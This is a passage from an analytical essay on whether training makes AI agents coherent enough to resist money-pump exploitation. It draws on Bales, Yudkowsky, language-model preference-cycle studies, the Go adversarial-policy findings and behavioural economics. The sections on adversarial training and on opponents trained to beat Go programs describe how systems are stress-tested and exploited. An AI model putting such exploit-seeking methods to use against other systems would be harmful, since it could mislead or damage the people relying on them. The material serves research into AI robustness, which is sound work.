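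Training may also favour simple policies, and a ranking is a simple way to settle many choices at once. Storing a separate preference for every pair among 100 items takes 4,950 bits, while storing a ranking of them takes about 525. If training settles only some of the pairs and a ranking fits those, a learner that favours short descriptions will use the ranking for the rest. Without a bias like this, we should expect cycles, because if preferences for all 45 pairs among ten items were set at random, only about one pattern in ten million would have none.

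Bales gives two reasons why advanced AI systems might have fairly simple utility functions: simple functions are easier to compute with, and successful agents may tend towards simplicity in general. A counting argument also suggests that training neural networks favours simple policies. If a policy depends on only a few of a network's weights, the others can take any value without changing it, so more settings of the weights produce that policy and training is more likely to arrive at one of them.

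But a simple policy can be exploitable. The coffee drinker's cycle comes from one short rule about sugar, and a learner that favoured simplicity might well choose that rule over a long list of exceptions that avoided the cycle. A preference for simplicity removes a cycle only if the simplest policy that scores well in training is consistent.

Finally, developers can train an agent in many different environments. If going in circles lowers its score in most of them, a general method for comparing outcomes may serve the agent better than a separate habit for each, and the agent could use that method in new environments. Yudkowsky's argument seems to need something like this, since he specifies in his Arbital article that the optimisation must be general as well as strong. Variety alone is not enough, because even a thousand environments would not lower a cyclic agent's score if they offered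 only one-off choices. The method also has to keep working beyond the range of training, and developers could not be sure what an agent using it would value there.

*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, another forum essay, is more sceptical. It argues that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is unlikely to produce strong coherence, the kind of goal-directedness that an expected utility maximiser has. The formula shows that an unvisited situation gives no direct signal, but it can't settle this disagreement, because how far a correction spreads depends on how a particular network represents its choices.

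### Adversarial training supplies the exploiter

Developers also look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems. In adversarial training, a second program searches for inputs on which the agent does badly, and the developers train the agent on what it finds. If they reward this program whenever the agent loses, it can discover the disposition, make the offers that exploit it and gain by making them. If the program ran the pump in one episode in a thousand, the expected gain from removing the disposition would rise to 0.001, the same as the gain from the routine improvement.

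*Agency and Coherence* draws a similar contrast with a population of simple replicators that start out with random reflexes, some of which lead them in circles. Among inanimate matter, these replicators fall into traps only when traps happen to come up. Once coherent replicators appear, they seek out the incoherent ones and live off them, so selection against incoherence becomes stronger. The essay notes that developers mostly train AI models alone, which puts them under gentler pressure, but suggests that even this pressure will add up with enough training. That seems right for traps that come up occasionally, but a trap that never comes up creates no pressure, however long training lasts.

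If a disposition disappears during adversarial training, that shows training can remove a weakness that somebody exploits. Bales and Yudkowsky could both accept this. The same goes for self-play, in which an agent competes against copies of itself, whenever the copies can profit from its mistakes. To test the disputed case, developers would have to keep every series that exploits a particular disposition out of training, then check whether the disposition disappeared anyway. For example, they could train the coding agent against an attacker that exploits its cycle among file formats, then offer it payment plans. If its cycle among payment plans had disappeared too, that would be evidence of generalisation.

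### The price of full immunity

Even when training could remove a disposition, developers might do better to work on something else, and Bales counts this against full immunity. In the rare money pump example, developers would gain a thousand times as much from the routine improvement as from removing the disposition, if both took the same effort.

Bales's other main concern is computation. An agent that describes the world with 30 yes-or-no facts distinguishes more than a billion possible states, and an exact expected-utility calculation may need a credence and a utility for each. Some researchers think an agent that behaved as if it had done the calculation would face the same obstacle, because its dispositions would amount to a solution to the same intractable problem. Bales replies that an agent can approximate or use a coarser description. With ten facts, for example, it distinguishes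 only 1,024 states.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any agent with limited computing power. In an example from his Arbital article, an agent estimates the probability that a mathematical statement A is true. The agent may give a higher probability when asked about A together with B, a lemma that helps to prove A, because thinking about B makes A look more likely. These answers are incoherent, since A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. To avoid all such mistakes, the agent would have to think of every useful lemma before it answered.

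A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* shows how a less coherent agent can beat a more coherent one in a race. One agent takes 1 unit of time per step and never makes an incoherent move. The other takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move on 1% of steps. If one incoherent move loses the race, the faster agent still wins more than half of all races of up to 68 steps, since its chance of completing 68 steps without one is 0.99^68, or about 50.5%. In longer races, the coherent agent wins more often. The commenter adds that the calculation no longer holds once a coherent agent is present to exploit the other.

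Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits, and he weakens the claim that advanced AI will avoid being exploited. A system might only approximate an agent that nobody can exploit, within the limits of its computing power. It might behave as an expected utility maximiser only in the situations it is most likely to meet, or only where exploitation is most likely, which could include most of its dealings with people. Because the drawbacks and benefits are hard to assess, he claims only that optimisation will push systems towards immunity, mainly where they are likely to need it.

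Bales's weaker claim fits the policy-gradient formula fairly well, since a situation's influence on training depends on both how often it occurs and how much is at stake. But the formula covers situations in training, and Bales is mostly concerned with those a system will meet in use. He notes that developers currently optimise systems in a training environment, so we might expect coherence mainly in similar environments. A system that never traded in training could start a job that involves a lot of trading with its cycles intact. It would begin to lose money, and its developers could retrain it or replace it with a competitor's system. The pressure would reach the disposition only after somebody had begun exploiting it or ordinary events had begun exposing it.

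### Neutral dispositions can drift

An agent can lose a disposition during training even when losing it doesn't improve the agent's score, because training changes the network's weights for other reasons and those changes can alter the disposition too. Suppose that enough of this drift makes all eight possible patterns of pairwise preferences among A, B and C equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so an agent that began with a cycle has a three-in-four chance of ending up without one, and an agent that began with a consistent ranking has a one-in-four chance of ending up with a cycle.

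Some training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If nothing else acts on a weight and it shrinks by 0.01% per step, it falls to about 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps. A preference that depended on such weights would fade, but the agent would not necessarily become coherent. If it ended up accepting or refusing paid swaps at random, it could still pay for a series of swaps that left it with what it had at the start.

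Training can also actively preserve an exploitable disposition that raises the agent's score. Suppose an agent cares about its total reward, and an offer gives it 1 unit of reward now but takes away 2 units ten steps later. Accepting loses 1 unit overall. But if developers train the agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as only about 0.7 units, so training rewards the agent for accepting even though it experiences the full loss every time. A quick rule of thumb might also survive training if the time it saves is worth more than the reward it loses through occasional mistakes. Developers can also reward an exploitable disposition on purpose, for example by penalising a forbidden kind of act regardless of its results.

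Training on an unrelated task could remove or bring back a disposition that doesn't affect the score. But if the disposition raises the score, further training will tend to restore it whenever drift weakens it.

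## What has been measured in language models and game-playing systems

Language models offer a partial test of whether exploitable dispositions disappear when nobody exploits them. Developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that score well, and probably very few training episodes use a money pump against a model. If more capable models still have fewer cycles in their preferences, something other than exploitation must explain it. Several research groups have counted such cycles. More capable models tend to have fewer, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions, and its cause is hard to determine.

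### Noise, mistakes and cyclic preferences

A language model can pick A over B, B over C and C over A without having cyclic preferences, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, but gives the answer that fits its ranking only 80% of the time. If we ask about each pair once, its answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. If it gives the fitting answer 99% of the time, that falls to about 1%. Asking each question many times and taking the most common answer removes nearly all of these cycles.

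A model's answers can also form a cycle because of factual errors. If they rank city A as larger than B, B as larger than C, and C as larger than A, at least one answer is false. Learning the correct sizes would remove the cycle without changing the model's preferences.

Neither remedy removes a cyclic preference. The coffee drinker would give the same three answers every time, and she isn't mistaken about how much sugar is in the cups.

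An exploiter might profit from noise, mistakes or cyclic preferences. A noisy model that holds A may occasionally pay a cent for B, and will then probably pay another cent to get A back. But only a model with a cyclic preference has to give up something it wants in order to stop. So Bales's worry about a successor that wants the wrong thing doesn't apply to noise or mistakes. Training that makes a model steadier or better informed could reduce the number of observed cycles without changing any cyclic preferences.

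### Fewer cycles in more capable models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 chat models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model would choose one over the other. Then they drew sets of three outcomes at random and checked the model's preferences among them for cycles.

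Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of these sets. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate of cycles fell sharply as models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose, and that it was below 1% in the largest models.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Each time the model considers an outcome, the outcome's utility is drawn at random from a bell curve with its own average and spread. The better this function predicts choices left out of the fitting, the closer the model is to having a single ranking with some noise. The predictions improved with scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4% of the left-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination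 of model and subject.

None of these models received what they chose, so answering carelessly may have had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions, usually taken from the website Quora, and answered the one it picked. In another, it chose between two professional tasks and started work on the one it picked.

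On the questions, the correlation between a model's capability and its rate of cycles was −0.67, where −1 would mean that cycles fell in a straight line as capability rose. But some of the weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option was in a particular position. Without them, the correlation across the other 14 models was −0.60, and a correlation based only on the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was −0.25, which could easily be chance.

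Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models chose more decisively. This makes the fall in cycles harder to interpret, because the researchers counted cycles in the models' actual choices. A more decisive model will produce fewer cycles from noise even if its underlying preferences are just as cyclic. The problem is smaller for Mazeika and colleagues, who asked each question repeatedly.

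Cycles would also do less damage if they were mostly among options that a model values almost equally, since an exploiter could then charge very little for each swap. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* cites evidence that people's violations of transitivity are concentrated among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for noise. A low rate of cycles in a language model may therefore be no better than the rate in people, who still have exploitable dispositions.

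### Which option comes first

The order of the options affects many models' choices. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" when Mazeika and colleagues offered it $3,000 as option A and a car as option B, and answered "A" again when they swapped the two. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order.

Mazeika and colleagues think a model that always answers "A", whichever option is listed first, is indifferent between the options and has no other way to show it in a forced choice. When they average its answers over both orders of the options, it counts as choosing each option half the time. Utility functions fitted to these averages predict choices much better than those fitted without averaging, which supports their reading.

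But the same behaviour could come from a gap in GPT-4o's preferences. If it were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, one extra dollar should make it choose the money in both orders. If it had a gap, it might still answer "A" in both orders at $2,900 and at $3,100. An exploiter who controlled the order could then sell it the car for $3,100 by listing the car first, and buy the car back for $2,900 by listing the money first, leaving the model $200 worse off. The three amounts in the example are too far apart to distinguish exact indifference from a gap.

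Wang and colleagues, by contrast, think their results are more representative with the position-biased models included, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position or from inconsistent values. This seems right for exploitation, since a dealer can present offers in any order. It is less helpful for explaining the trend. If a model always picks the first option and the researchers randomise the order, its answers will form a cycle in about a quarter of all sets of three options. Removing that habit would greatly reduce the number of cycles, but would be little evidence that the model's values had become consistent.

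Averaging over different orders can even create a ranking that the model never used. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and not causing physical harm. They used six sets of stories of decreasing severity, each in two orders, for 12 tests per model and 60 in total.

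Reversing the order changed a model's ranking, or changed where it failed to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it as the second least bad. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 tests, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the result of any individual test.

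This is a reason for caution about the figure of less than 1%, which also comes from averaged answers. Averaging is a reasonable way to find out what a model values overall, but the average may not predict how the model responds to someone trying to exploit it with particular offers in a particular order.

### Whether a single ranking fits

A majority cycle is only the most extreme way in which noisy choices can fail to fit a ranking. Researchers can also look at how strongly the model prefers each option. Write p(A,B) for the probability that it picks A over B. *Strong stochastic transitivity* is the condition that

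p(A,C) ≥ max[p(A,B), p(B,C)] whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least ½

Put simply, if a model usually prefers A to B and usually prefers B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as reliably as it does either of those. Suppose it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time:

| It picks A over C | Strong stochastic transitivity | Majority choices form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the time | satisfied | no |
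| 60% of the time | violated by 20 percentage points | no |
| 30% of the time | violated by 50 percentage points | yes |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applies this condition to seven models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, 50 US cities by population, and 50 isotopes by half-life. They compared every pair within each set in both orders and under four wordings.

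Some violations would turn up by chance even if a model had a single ranking, so the researchers estimated how many to expect. They scored each item by its average rate of winning against the others, then estimated how the chance of winning depended on the gap between two items' scores, without assuming a particular shape for that relationship. From this they simulated many sets of answers and measured the average violation in each. The models' real answers violated the condition significantly more than the simulated answers in nearly every combination of model and subject. When the researchers looked only at answers to one wording in one order, they found significant violations in every combination.

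One of these was a true cycle. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The result counts slightly less against Mazeika and colleagues than it appears to, because the simulated models had the same kind of noise for every item. The version Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, and this alone can violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, let A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and ½ for each of the others. The model will pick B over C about 92% of the time, but A over C only about 74% of the time, because the utility of A varies so much. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the model's majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. Unequal noise can't explain the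 cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices, but it might explain some of the other violations.

The earlier suggestion that a model switches between several consistent rankings helps predict many of these choices but can't explain all of them. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four subjects, even though the model violated the condition on all four. Other models seemed to use several rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order, so these rankings look more like competing mistakes than competing values.

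Wasson and colleagues tested the idea of several rankings more directly, and it did badly. They checked each of their 60 tests against three conditions:

| Condition | Tests that met it |
|---|---|
| For every pair, the model follows one ranking at least half the time | 36 |
| For every pair, it follows one ranking at least 90% of the time | 8 |
| Its choices could come from switching between consistent rankings | 13 |

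Random answers would almost never meet the first condition, because seven principles make 21 pairs and only about one in 400 patterns of answers fits any ranking. So 36 out of 60 is a sign of real structure, though that structure is usually weak. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight tests that met the 90% condition.

Fewer tests fit several rankings than fit one because switching between rankings limits how often a model can make each choice. If a model uses a ranking with A above B 90% of the time, and one with B above C 90% of the time, then it must use one with A above C at least 80% of the time. A model that picked A over C only 60% of the time would still fit a single weak ranking, but no mixture of consistent rankings could produce its choices. *Multiple latent orderings* uses a less strict test, which checks whether a mixture predicts choices better than one ranking does and also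 allows the model to choose at random some of the time.

Consistency also depends on what the choice is about. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described by only two numbers, the expected return and a measure of risk. The models' choices were transitive in all or nearly all cases, and the models reliably rejected investments that were worse in both respects. But adding a clearly inferior third investment or moving an option within the list could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, so the instability affects its choices only when two options are close.

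Two numbers are much easier to weigh consistently against each other than loyalty and physical harm are. A model might be nearly impossible to money-pump when trading investments and still be easy to lead through a cycle of choices on moral questions.

### What makes models more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues tested only chat models, which developers had *fine-tuned*, or trained further after the initial stage of learning to predict text. The larger models may also have had better fine-tuning, so their trend can't separate the effect of scale from that of fine-tuning.

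Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked at scale and reasoning separately. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A set might run from a slight loosening of a censorship law to its complete repeal. They compared each version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model picks the slight loosening over some statement, and prefers complete repeal to the slight loosening, it should pick complete repeal over that statement too.

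The models nearly always knew which version was better. When they compared two versions directly, they picked the more attractive one about 97% of the time. But they often failed to carry this over to the other comparisons. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model never became less likely to pick the outcome as it got better:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
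| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning here means working through the question in writing before answering. It greatly helped all three versions of GPT-5.4, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. It made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Size had no clear effect. Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that Mini benefits from being trained on the output of larger models.

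Their measure can fail a model whose preferences don't form a cycle. For example, a model that picks one version over a statement 90% of the time and a slightly better version over it 85% of the time fails, although it prefers both versions to the statement. The measure also passes a model that ignores the improvements and gives the same answer for all seven versions. This may have helped Opus, whose choices changed unusually little from one version to the next. The scores are therefore not rates of cyclic preference, and a model with a higher score isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

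Ajayi and colleagues had one useful comparison for the effect of fine-tuning, between two versions of GLM-4.5. The base model, trained only to predict text, scored 10.1%, while the finished model scored 79.5% without reasoning. But they had to score the base model by the probability it gave each answer instead of by counting 20 answers. That made the test stricter, because a tie passes and even a tiny dip fails, and exact probabilities hardly ever tie, whereas counts out of 20 often do. The base model's choices followed a rising curve more closely than those of the average model in the study, though it scored below average on a separate test of how well its choices could be predicted. Fine-tuning probably made GLM-4.5 more consistent, but by much less than the two percentages suggest.

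Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several target attitudes to risk, and its choices matched the targets closely. Developers who reward choices that fit a particular utility function can make a model consistent over those choices, whether or not anyone has exploited its earlier preferences. This only helps with preferences that developers set out to shape or that change along with them.

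Models might also be consistent because they imitate consistent people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the currencies had exactly the same value. They added that people nevertheless preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a guaranteed sum and a lottery that was equally likely to pay 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

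Both models accepted the guaranteed sum more often when it was in the currency that people liked. The effect weakened as the sum fell from 10 units to 8 and then to 5, so the models copied people less when they had to give up more to do so. In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models' own choices were more loss-averse when the paper reported a stronger effect, even though the paper described loss aversion as a bias.

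This is imitation of something in the prompt, which may work differently from imitation learned in training. Both models are also old. Still, if training on human text has a similar effect, a model could pick up people's fairly consistent preferences along with their occasional cycles, without any pressure against exploitable dispositions. In a study by Ajayi and colleagues, models answering without reasoning scored 68% on average for questions about life and species, but only about 40% for religion and personal freedom, where people disagree much more. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in the text they learned from.

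In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also helped supervise the study by Wang and colleagues, argues that predicting text makes some cycles unavoidable. He points out that an agent picks the option with the highest expected value, whereas a language model picks an answer that is likely to come next. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to event A, 40% to event B, and 80% to one or the other happening. If it always gives the likelier answer, its answers will be that A won't happen, that B won't happen, and that one of them will.

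Something similar can happen with preferences. In the earlier example, a model gives equal weight to the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, so its likelier answers are A over B, B over C and C over A. If it always gives the likelier answer, its preferences will form a cycle even with no noise.

Goldstein assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent across different questions and that it remains uncertain about which preferences to express. Fine-tuning might make a model nearly certain about many of them, which would weaken the argument for those cases. He also allows that the problem may disappear within a single conversation, where the model has access to its earlier answers. An exploiter would then have to make his offers in separate conversations. The argument also doesn't establish how common cycles are. Even if training can't remove some of them, they could occur in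 fewer than 1% of cases.

Scale by itself is the least well supported of these explanations. Reasoning at the time of answering helps some models substantially, and fine-tuning can shape preferences, but neither finding shows that models lose cyclic preferences because those preferences could be exploited. The evidence fits Yudkowsky's view that general improvements in thinking spread to untested choices, but it fits equally well with the possibility that models learned mostly consistent preferences from people in the first place.

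### Choosing and trading

In all these experiments, a model chooses between options. None measures how much a model loses when it is given an item and offered a series of paid swaps. This matters because a model with cyclic preferences could still avoid a loss by reasoning ahead or remembering earlier offers, as a traveller with a gap in her preferences can. It might also refuse to pay for a swap that it would accept for free.

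Preferences measured this way may also have little influence on what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found that, when asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the outcome with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. As Wang and colleagues report, Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives to make them work harder and found no reliable effect, even though single utility functions predicted the same models' forced choices well. If a preference appears only when a researcher asks about it, it is unlikely to make the model do worse in ordinary use, so training is unlikely to change it.

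*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with their choices in particular situations. For example, a model might say whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then choose whether a car should swerve to hit one person, or two, instead of five. The probability of following a given principle shifted by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Wang and colleagues object that the car scenario is as hypothetical as the principle, so this doesn't compare what models say with what they do. It also doesn't test for cyclic preferences, because someone who would sacrifice one person but not two to save five has changed their answer in response to a different case, and may have transitive preferences.

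The study by Wang and colleagues may show how preferences can survive when training doesn't test them. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, models chose the shorter one more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. More capable models showed this pattern more strongly. They also preferred questions that invited abstract reflection to the practical questions people actually ask. The researchers find these preferences hard to explain by training, since developers reward models for tedious and practical work.

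One possible explanation is that developers usually assign the task. A model that does the sorting well gets a high score even if it would have picked another task. Its preference between tasks doesn't affect the score, just as cyclic preferences among payment plans don't affect the score of a coding agent that never pays for anything. An exploitable preference could persist in the same way, though these preferences aren't exploitable in themselves.

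### A weakness in strong Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go are the best-known case of very capable systems that kept a serious weakness. Programs that learned by playing against themselves became stronger than any human player. In 2023, researchers reported that opponents trained specifically to beat such programs could do so. Attempts to defend the programs were only partly successful, according to work published in 2024.

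Although each program's opponent in self-play gained by exploiting its mistakes, self-play probably missed the weakness because that opponent was a copy of the program and likely to misjudge the same positions. The copy won't play towards a position if it underestimates that position's value, so the position may rarely come up, and training then has little chance to correct the mistake. The purpose-trained opponents, by contrast, were rewarded for finding whatever would beat that particular program.

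This was an error of play, not a cyclic preference. A Go program ranks winning above losing, with no cycle, and it loses because it wrongly predicts where a move will lead. Unlike the coffee drinker, it could correct its mistake without giving up any of its preferences.

The case therefore supports Bales only in part. It is good evidence that intense training for performance can leave a damaging weakness in place if the training rarely exposes it, and that having an opponent is not enough to remove the weakness if the opponent shares it. It doesn't show how often training leaves similar weaknesses in preferences. A Go program has to judge an enormous number of positions, and it can get most of them right and still get others wrong. A consistent ranking of a few options is much simpler, so a system might learn one from limited experience and apply it to offers it has never seen.

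## What happens to people, animals and firms with and without losses

Economists have run a test on people that the language-model studies lack. They find someone with an exploitable disposition, trade against it until she loses money, and check whether she still has it afterwards. Some also check what she chooses when nobody is trading against it. Research on markets and natural selection adds cases where the disposition survives strong competition.

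### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

These experiments use preference reversal, in which someone chooses one of two bets but puts a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a bigger prize. People chose one bet from each pair and later bid for every bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning often bid more for the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that bidders start from the size of the prize and adjust downwards, so they bid too much if they stop adjusting too soon.

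Suppose a woman chooses a 90% chance of $4 over a 20% chance of $20, but would buy or sell the first bet for $3 and the second for $5. If a dealer sells her the second bet for $5, swaps it for the first, and buys that back for $3, she ends up with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, money-pumped people who showed preference reversals, and the reversals subsided. They may subside without an arbitrageur too. In another experiment, people bid in a repeated auction and learned the result immediately. They reversed their preferences in the first round, but by the fifth their bids generally agreed with their choices. This did not happen when people priced the bets individually five times, without competing bidders. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals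 and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that open arbitrage against individuals is unusual in everyday markets. Some anomalies fade there without it, and others persist even among professional dealers.

A language model may not learn from its losses as the people in these experiments did. If its weights stay fixed after training, it can learn from a loss only while it has a record of it, so it may accept the same losing trades in its next conversation.

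### Whether the lesson spreads

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that people who became consistent under market-like discipline stayed consistent in choices without it, even when those choices were hypothetical and involved environmental lotteries. People lose no money by answering a hypothetical question wrongly, so losses in that setting can't explain the change. This is the closest human counterpart to training the coding agent out of its cycle among file formats and then offering it payment plans.

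The result is evidence against the view that a disposition will survive wherever it does no harm. Yudkowsky expects corrections to spread to other choices, and here one did. But the correction began with discipline aimed at the same disposition in a similar task, since people were judging lotteries in both settings. The result therefore provides little evidence about a disposition that has never caused a loss anywhere.

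Cherry and colleagues also observed that people stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated. In the example above, the woman could cut her price for the long shot from $5 to $2.90 and keep the same choice. She has to lower the price of the bet she overprices, because if she took a dollar off both, she would still price the long shot higher.

This looks more like fixing a mistake than giving up a preference. Braga (2003) explains in *Preference Reversal* that the phenomenon seems to imply either intransitive preferences or preferences that depend on how they are elicited. If people overprice long shots because they start from the prize, the same bad habit affects their prices in both settings, and they can correct it without giving up anything they want. The experiment doesn't show that a willingness to give up a real preference, such as one of the coffee drinker's,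 would spread between settings.

Other anomalies take longer to disappear. People who are given an object and then offered a swap tend to keep the object more often than standard theory predicts. *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2010) describes John List's 2003 finding that the most experienced dealers in a well-functioning market did not show this reluctance to trade. Those dealers made at least six trades a month and had typically done so for several years.

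Engelmann and Hollard distinguish uncertainty about which object one wants from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that uncertainty about trading matters more. If so, experience may make dealers comfortable with trading without changing what they value. Similarly, an AI agent could learn to handle one kind of transaction without changing any of its preferences.

Dealers who trade badly may also quit, leaving those who were consistent all along, so comparing veterans with beginners can't separate learning from dropping out. *The Market* (List and Millimet, 2004) considers both possibilities and finds considerable evidence that markets do make people more rational. To separate learning from dropping out, *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* (List and Millimet, 2005) experimentally varied market experience among more than 380 people aged 6 to 18. It tested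 whether each person's choices could have come from a single ranking as prices and budgets changed. Not everyone complied with the assignment, so the paper gives only bounds on the effect.

### Markets that remove the losses

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes two ways economists use money pumps to rule out unusual preferences. Some argue that people with such preferences will go bankrupt and cease to matter. Others argue that ruinous series of trades are rare, so the preferences that would lead to them must be rare too. The second argument fails if something else prevents the losses, and Laibson shows that competition can prevent them.

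His simplest example is a shopper who thinks that eating an apple will save her life and so values the apple at $10 million. Her mistake costs her nothing, because the shop charges everyone the same price. She risks being overcharged only if she believes that one farm's apples alone will save her, and the farmer knows she believes this.

He also gives a full money pump. A consumer has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. She gives each later day half the weight of the present one, so on day 1 she values a plan at

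ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

where c₁ is what she consumes on day 1, and so on. She wrongly expects that tomorrow she will weigh days 2 and 3 equally. An arbitrageur with no competitors offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 for her original plan. The formula rates this just as highly, so she accepts. On day 2 she gives day 3 only half weight, and she accepts 1.84 and 0.92 in place of the two 1.46s.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
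|---|---|---|---|
| What she starts with | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| What she consumes if one arbitrageur makes all the offers | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| What she consumes if arbitrageurs compete | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When arbitrageurs have to compete to trade with her, they offer better terms. She trades her plan for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then trades the last two days back to 2 and 1, and has lost nothing. She still discounts the future and misjudges what she will want tomorrow, so if the traders merged into a monopoly, they could start exploiting her immediately.

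Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive economy no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. They conclude that the absence of such losses does not by itself distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones. The proof assumes that how much someone values consumption on one day does not depend on what she consumes on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces this assumption with a different condition on changing tastes.

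According to *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004), an earlier version of the work, money pumps become plausible when trading is costly, but only against people who are wrong about their own future behaviour. An AI agent that predicted its own behaviour well would avoid this kind of loss too, so it would have one less reason to change its preferences.

Sugden's *The Opportunity Criterion* models arbitrageurs who compete to trade with inconsistent consumers, and suggests that the overall effects of money pumps are then benign. But competition does not prevent every loss. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three successive days and trades to reach 3, 2 and 1. Her total is still six, so nobody has taken anything from her. Yet the original plan was better by the weights she uses on each of the three days. A selection process that measured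 only total wealth would not detect this loss.

People can also lose money for years without learning from it. Laibson cites a survey in which only 3% of printer buyers knew the price of ink per page when they bought the printer. He uses a model of bank fees to explain why competitors may not inform such customers. As an invented example, suppose an account costs a bank $100 to run. Half the customers pay $80 in fees they didn't foresee, and the other half avoid the fees by taking trouble they would pay $20 to be spared. The bank collects an average of $40 in fees per customer, so competition pushes the opening price down to $60. A rival that explained the fees and offered a $100 account without them would attract nobody, because anyone who understood the fees could keep the $60 account and avoid them with $20 worth of trouble.

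These customers are mistaken about prices, and their preferences may be consistent, but the example shows that exploitation doesn't always lead to correction. Those who profit from a weakness don't want to correct it, and others may gain nothing by correcting it. An AI agent's situation is different if the company that runs it bears its losses, because the company then has a reason to correct the agent and can retrain it.

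### Natural selection can favour a cycle

Bales cites the observation that many animals at least approximately satisfy the axioms that people violate as suggestive evidence that intelligence may make agents more exploitable. The animal evidence is mixed, even within one species of worm. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* reports that the worms' choices among foods fit a utility function. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* reports that worms preferred one chemical to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The cycle did not come from averaging over worms with different rankings.

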